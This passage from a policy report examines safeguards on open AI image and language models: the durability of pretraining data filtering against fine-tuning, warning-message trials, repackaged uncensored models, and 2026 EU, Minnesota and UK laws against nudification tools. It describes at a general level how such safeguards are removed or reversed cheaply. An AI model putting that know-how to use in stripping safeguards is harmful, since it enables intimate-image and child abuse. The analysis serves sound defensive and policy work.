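They then trained the models further on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. The safeguards developers usually add after the main training tend to fail within a few hundred steps.

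Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore use information it had never learned. A safeguard added after training made it harder for the models to use the passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information at the same time. The researchers point out that a person with such a search tool could also look up the information without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

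Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data without toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Harassing someone with an image tool takes very little specialist knowledge, so the biology result may not apply to it.

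### Why leaving something out differs from adding a filter

Deleting FaceFusion's nudity check restores the full ability at once, because the model still has it. If a model never learned an ability, deleting code won't add it. Someone has to train the model, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill.

Developers can also train a finished model to suppress something it has learned. This changes the weights, so a user can't undo it by editing a line of code, but much of the ability may survive. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary later training of image generators, of the kind people use to add a new subject or style, can weaken or reverse the suppression. A user could therefore undo a safeguard by accident. Li and colleagues propose a method that lasted better in their tests. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not have this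 problem, since training them on unrelated Wikipedia text left their knowledge of the selected biology unchanged.

### Later tests of filtered models

Three later studies are less encouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear for technical reasons unrelated to the missing data. The runs were short, and part of the conclusion applies only to them, but the result casts doubt on whether missing information alone explains the filtered model's resistance to tampering.

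Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tried the same approach on models that biologists use to study proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data and compared models of five sizes. Predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved from the smallest model to the largest, but only 36% as much with filtering as without it. For other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large, so filtering did little harm there. However, further training restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time or less, even in the largest model.

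Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing *Deep Ignorance*'s filter would cost less than $100 at current rates, assuming the person already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably afford thousands more. They expected data to be the main obstacle. The biology documents they used came from a project whose datasets and test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

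Image generators are more relevant to most of the abuse that maintainers of face-swapping and image tools deal with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Child-safety groups have recommended removing pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two.

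Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing pictures of children from training data, using a harmless type of picture as a stand-in for abuse images. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in images. The best detected 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. They concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Even a perfect filter would not protect an open model, because further training can reintroduce what it removed. Filtering also made the models worse at generating harmless subjects associated with children, such as playgrounds.

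The contrast with biology probably has a lot to do with data. Specialist documents on a dangerous subject are scarce, while pictures of people are easy to find, and an image generator needs few of them to learn a new face. Leaving a capability out of a model delays people longest when the material needed to restore it is hard to get. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes filtering as one of the most durable defences, but recommends using it alongside others. That description seems right for specialist knowledge, but the evidence that filtering lasts is much weaker for intimate imagery.

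The developers who told Widder and colleagues that any safeguard could be removed were therefore right, but they were wrong to treat them all as equally easy to remove. Restoring knowledge that a model lacks may require a dataset that few people have.

### Trials of warning messages

The best evidence that small obstacles deter people comes from a series of randomised trials led by the Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard. The researchers ran a real fitness website for men that carried advertisements for fake pornography sites. When visitors clicked on an advertisement, the software randomly sent them either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a warning first. The researchers counted how many then tried to enter. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers.

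In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child abuse material. The trial in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the abuse of image tools, because its advertisement offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

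| Trial | People | Warning | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2017–2019 | 419 in five groups | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 73% | 48% |
| Picture-upload site, 2019–2020 | 528 in three groups | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with an added animation |

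CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime-prevention programmes, rates the warnings "Effective" on the basis of these two trials. In a third trial with 474 people, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), some of the warnings pointed visitors towards confidential help instead of threatening them. These messages deterred about as many visitors as the threatening ones did.

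The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the picture-upload trial, the text warning about doubled the odds of giving up, but the data are compatible with a multiplier anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2. Clicking "enter" is also very different from uploading a picture of an ex-girlfriend, and some visitors may only have been curious about the pornography.

The design also mixes two kinds of friction, the warning itself and the extra page people had to get past. Some might have left at that page even without a warning. This hardly matters for a maintainer, since an extra step is also an obstacle, but a future trial could separate the two effects by showing some visitors a neutral page.

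People's behaviour after the warning fits the idea that obstacles mainly stop the less committed. Of the 177 people who saw the text warning, 79 went no further. Of the 98 who continued to the entrance page, 78% tried to enter, compared with 64% of the unwarned visitors who reached it, apparently because the warning had already turned away many who would have hesitated anyway.

### Warnings on search engines

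Larger studies have since tested warnings on people who search for child abuse material. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries where Google revised its warning with five that had no warning throughout. The revised version put more emphasis on consequences and on getting help. It reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by an estimated 3.8 percentage points compared with the old warning. The study covered more than a million sessions, but it wasn't randomised and several of its authors worked at Google. It measured only the benefit of revising an existing warning, so a warning's full effect could be larger.

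Umbach and colleagues also cite a study of Pornhub in which 82% of users who received a warning did not search for such material again in the same session. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have stopped without a warning.

The least encouraging result comes from Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymity network Tor. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nine messages on seven days, when users triggered 162,873 warnings. Every active message led more people to click on a link to help than a neutral one did. But the researchers detected no fall across the campaign in the proportion of searches that triggered a warning. People who have already installed software to hide their identities may be harder to deter. Ahmia had also blocked these searches for years, which could have driven many people away before the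 study began.

Some users report a stronger effect from warnings than these counts suggest. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for abuse material. Of those who had seen a warning, three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The summary figure combines the two responses, although reflecting is much easier than changing.

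### What carries over to open tools

The trials support the prediction that restrictions can deter unskilled users, but they don't measure how well a filter in a program would do so. A website's owner can show the warning to every visitor, while a user of an open-source program can permanently delete it. Someone who has spent an evening installing face-swapping software is also probably more committed than someone who clicked on an advertisement. A message about the police may be less convincing when the program runs offline on a private computer.

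The bigger difference is that one skilled person can remove an obstacle for everybody. If someone spends $100 restoring a missing ability and shares the result with 1,000 people, those people pay nothing and don't need to know how to train a model. Raising the cost tenfold doesn't stop them unless it deters everyone who might do the work.

This kind of repackaging is already common for language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards people had deliberately removed between January 2024 and March 2026. Others had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, often in a compressed form that runs on a home computer, and these copies stay available after the original disappears. The company also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious.

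Three actors had made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. A platform that removed their accounts could take down more than 4,000 files, although other people could upload them again. Each new model also has to be repackaged, so users who rely on repackaged versions may have to wait.

Once someone has repackaged a tool, an unskilled user only has to find a copy and trust it. The website trials are most relevant here because people look for copies through search engines and hosting platforms, which can show warnings that no fork can remove. A warning on Hugging Face to someone searching for a tool to undress people would closely resemble those Prichard and colleagues tested.

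No published trial appears to have randomised a safeguard in an open tool. For tools on a website, researchers could build on Bouchaud and Semenzin's decoy image editors, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. Similar decoys could randomly show visitors no message, a neutral extra page or a legal warning, then record how many still asked to undress someone. For downloaded software, several projects without a nudity filter could add one on randomly chosen dates, while researchers tracked downloads of the official versions and of unfiltered forks. If official downloads fell and fork downloads rose by the same amount, the filter would mostly have moved people to the forks.

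## Laws that reach the people who publish tools

Maintainers chose almost all the limits described so far, or hosts required them. In 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, Minnesota and the United Kingdom turned to regulating the tools. Laws of this kind can make it illegal to publish a program, even if the developer never uses it to make an abusive image.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists forbidden practices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

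The Act calls the people who supply a system providers and those who use one deployers. A provider breaks the new rules in either of two situations:

- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable result that users can reproduce "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

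A provider can therefore break the ban without intending any abuse, but a deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. If an editing tool exposes someone by accident, its user has not broken the ban.

The regulation's preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use and acting on reports of abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A licence that forbids sexual deepfakes restricts use, but a maintainer who relied on it alone would have trouble showing that it prevented any.

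The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish pictures, clothing try-on apps that expose nothing, or edits that do not make an existing image more revealing. Tools for making sexual images of real people can also be legal, but they must be distributed with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A downloadable program would have difficulty meeting this condition, since a leader of the face-swapping project saw no practical way to check consent even in the project's own chat server.

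Article 2(12) of the AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not systems that fall under Article 5, so an open licence doesn't make a prohibited system lawful. Under the new preamble, which refers directly to open-source releases, the way a provider distributes a system affects which corrective measures are reasonable.

### An unpaid maintainer's image editor

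Suppose a volunteer in Lyon publishes an image editor under an open licence. It changes backgrounds and clothing in response to written requests, and it will also alter a photo to make the person in it appear naked. The project's page doesn't mention this ability.

Undressing people is not the editor's intended purpose, so only the second situation could apply. Anyone can make the editor do it by typing a sentence, and it is easy to foresee that some people will, since most of the popular editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested carried out such a request. If the editor has no safeguards, the volunteer would seem to be in breach.

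The volunteer's best defence may be that the editor is not a commercial product. Under the Act's definitions, placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. A hobby project with no income may fall outside that definition, but one that advertises a paid online version probably doesn't. A cautious volunteer couldn't count on this defence, because the ban also applies to putting a system into service, and the definition of that term does not mention commerce.

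If the volunteer adds a nudity filter, its adequacy depends partly on whether people could foreseeably get around it "without significant technical modification". A filter that users can switch off in a settings menu would probably fail this test. Retraining the model on new pictures looks like a significant modification. Deleting one line of code falls between the two, and this case matters most for open-source tools. A court might ask how much of the program must change, or how much skill the change takes. If skill is the measure, a filter that was adequate in 2022 may not be adequate now that AI coding assistants can make the edit for a beginner.

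In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced draft guidelines on the new bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may clarify this point but are unlikely to settle it, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

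If a user later reports a way past the filter, the volunteer has to take reasonable corrective measures. For a website, that could include monitoring for misuse and blocking accounts. For a downloadable program, it presumably means fixing the official version, because the volunteer can't change copies on other people's computers. Someone who deletes the filter and publishes a fork would probably be the provider of that fork and be legally responsible for it separately.

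A person who uses the editor at home to make a fake nude image of a neighbour may fall outside the AI Act altogether, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. In such a case, the Act may place stricter duties on the volunteer who wrote the editor than on the person who abused it. Criminal law may still apply to the abuser, and the Act does not rule out prosecution.

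Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A one-person company with a turnover of €100,000 could therefore be fined at most €7,000. A volunteer who isn't running a business has no turnover, so on a literal reading the only ceiling is €35 million. The Act requires penalties to be proportionate, so a ruinous fine for a hobbyist is very unlikely, though the €35 million figure may still frighten some hobbyists.

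The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. The ban may therefore not apply to someone who uploads model weights without a program to run them. In that case, it would not cover the add-on models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the EU's rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

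### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

Minnesota's law forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that was not in the original. Victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The state can also seek civil penalties, which AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts at $500,000 per violation.

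The statute defines "nudify" by whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part in an image belongs to the individual shown. The definition doesn't mention the developer's purpose or the individual's consent, so the clearest way to comply is to prevent the tool from producing such images.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how three women told lawmakers that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them. One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Lawmakers also received written testimony that over half of victims do not know who targeted them. This is a strong argument for regulating tools, because a victim can't sue an unknown person but may be able to identify the company whose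 software that person used.

Of the 198 lawmakers who voted, 197 supported the bill. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026. On 27 July, Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok service generates images, sued to block it. The law took effect on 1 August.

xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it restricts images by their content and is too broad. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may legitimately restrict. Gizmodo reports that the company's examples included shirtless men, people in swimwear and a satirical picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also complained that developers could break the law without meaning any harm. It calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 forbidden images would owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot.

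The state replied that xAI had chosen to challenge the whole law before anyone had enforced it, which is harder than challenging a particular penalty. To succeed, xAI would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, and the state said the company had effectively conceded that many applications are valid. The state also said that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI.

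The objection about swimwear is stronger than the one about sumo wrestlers. Minnesota's law uses the state criminal code's definition of intimate parts, which includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being, so a realistic beach picture could qualify without being sexual. The sumo picture may not meet the realism requirement, since many viewers would recognise it as a joke. The EU's text avoids much of this problem because it covers only exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, explicit sexual activity and similar cases, and allows images made with consent.

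The federal trial court refused xAI's request for emergency relief on 31 July. The US Justice Department filed in support of the company in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank also declined to suspend the law for the rest of the case. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*). He also found that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm. The ruling did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, 2026, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*).

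xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, a federal appeals court paused enforcement during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The pause therefore reveals little about how the judges see the free-speech argument. It may not help other developers either, because xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement only against xAI itself.

Volunteer maintainers would find Minnesota's law harder to obey than xAI would. Grok runs on xAI's servers, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the tool had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. The state argued that xAI would lose little because it could adjust its tool. The maintainer of a downloadable editor can adjust only the next version and can't switch off a function for people in one state.

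### British offences for making or supplying a tool

In the United Kingdom, the equivalent rules are part of criminal law. On 15 October 2026, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. "Purported" means that the images are fake. The offences concern making or supplying the tools, so police may investigate a developer who has never made an image of anyone. A program built and advertised to undress people is the obvious target. Whether the offences cover a general image editor depends on how the statute defines a generator.

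In February 2025, the British government announced a separate offence covering AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. It would punish people for possessing such a tool as well as for creating or distributing one, so someone who kept a private fork and never published it would also be committing a crime. Because the offence depends on what a tool was designed to do, it would spare the maintainer of an ordinary image generator that someone else had misused. The EU's rules could still hold that maintainer responsible for inadequate safeguards.

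### Anonymous authors and offshore sites

To use any of these laws, an authority or a victim has to find somebody to act against. Many maintainers use only a nickname, as the developer of ARTEX did, and a hosting company may know little more about them than an email address. A developer who lives outside Europe can ignore a European fine unless they have money or business there. Copies on foreign servers also stay available after a court orders the removal of a local one.

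Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, roughly one in six female members, and four men who appeared in deepfake pornography or whom the sites associated with it. These 50 include eight members, all women, who had manipulated images online at the time, and 22 whose portrait or biography appeared on a page beside a link to an AI tool. The researchers concluded that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strictest duties for online services apply only to the largest platforms.

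For 26 of the politicians, Google's index still contained records from domains that were no longer online, in some cases because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove such results automatically, and they want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. These companies have addresses and assets, so a regulator can reach them more easily than it can reach an anonymous programmer. The Commission seems to be following a similar strategy. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps.

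The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce abuse. The EU ban has applied for only a few days, and Minnesota's law was in force for about two months before the appeals court intervened. The change to Grok is an early sign that a large company will respond, but we can't infer anything from it about people who run open models at home.

### Which volunteers stop first

The developers who are easiest to reach often already try to limit abuse. They use their real names, answer users' questions and care about their reputation. The disclaimer in a typical open-source licence does not protect them from these laws, because it is an agreement with the program's users and can't bind anyone else, such as a regulator or a person shown in a photograph. A volunteer may also be unable to afford a lawyer to explain what "reasonable and adequate" means.

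Legal pressure could still delay new tools more than voluntary restraint does. In the earlier example of 50 equally capable developers, the expected wait for a feature was 0.4 years. If a law stopped 40 of them but couldn't reach the other ten because they were anonymous or abroad, the wait would rise to two years. Halving every developer's willingness to build the feature would raise it to only 0.8 years. But this calculation applies to features that don't exist yet, and programs that can undress people in photos have been public for years.

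For existing tools, the danger is that the 40 stop maintaining the versions with safeguards. If FaceFusion's developers closed the project for fear of a fine, they would stop updating its nudity check, while anonymous maintainers could continue developing forks without it. People who wanted to swap faces in a film would then have to choose among the forks, as ARTEX's legitimate users did after its withdrawal.

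Volunteers could instead add a filter and continue, as ReActor's developer did when GitHub blocked the project. That developer knew which rule the old version had broken and could publish a new version without paying a penalty. But a maintainer deciding whether to keep an image editor online under the EU's ban has only a general standard and draft guidelines to go by, and can close the repository at no cost.
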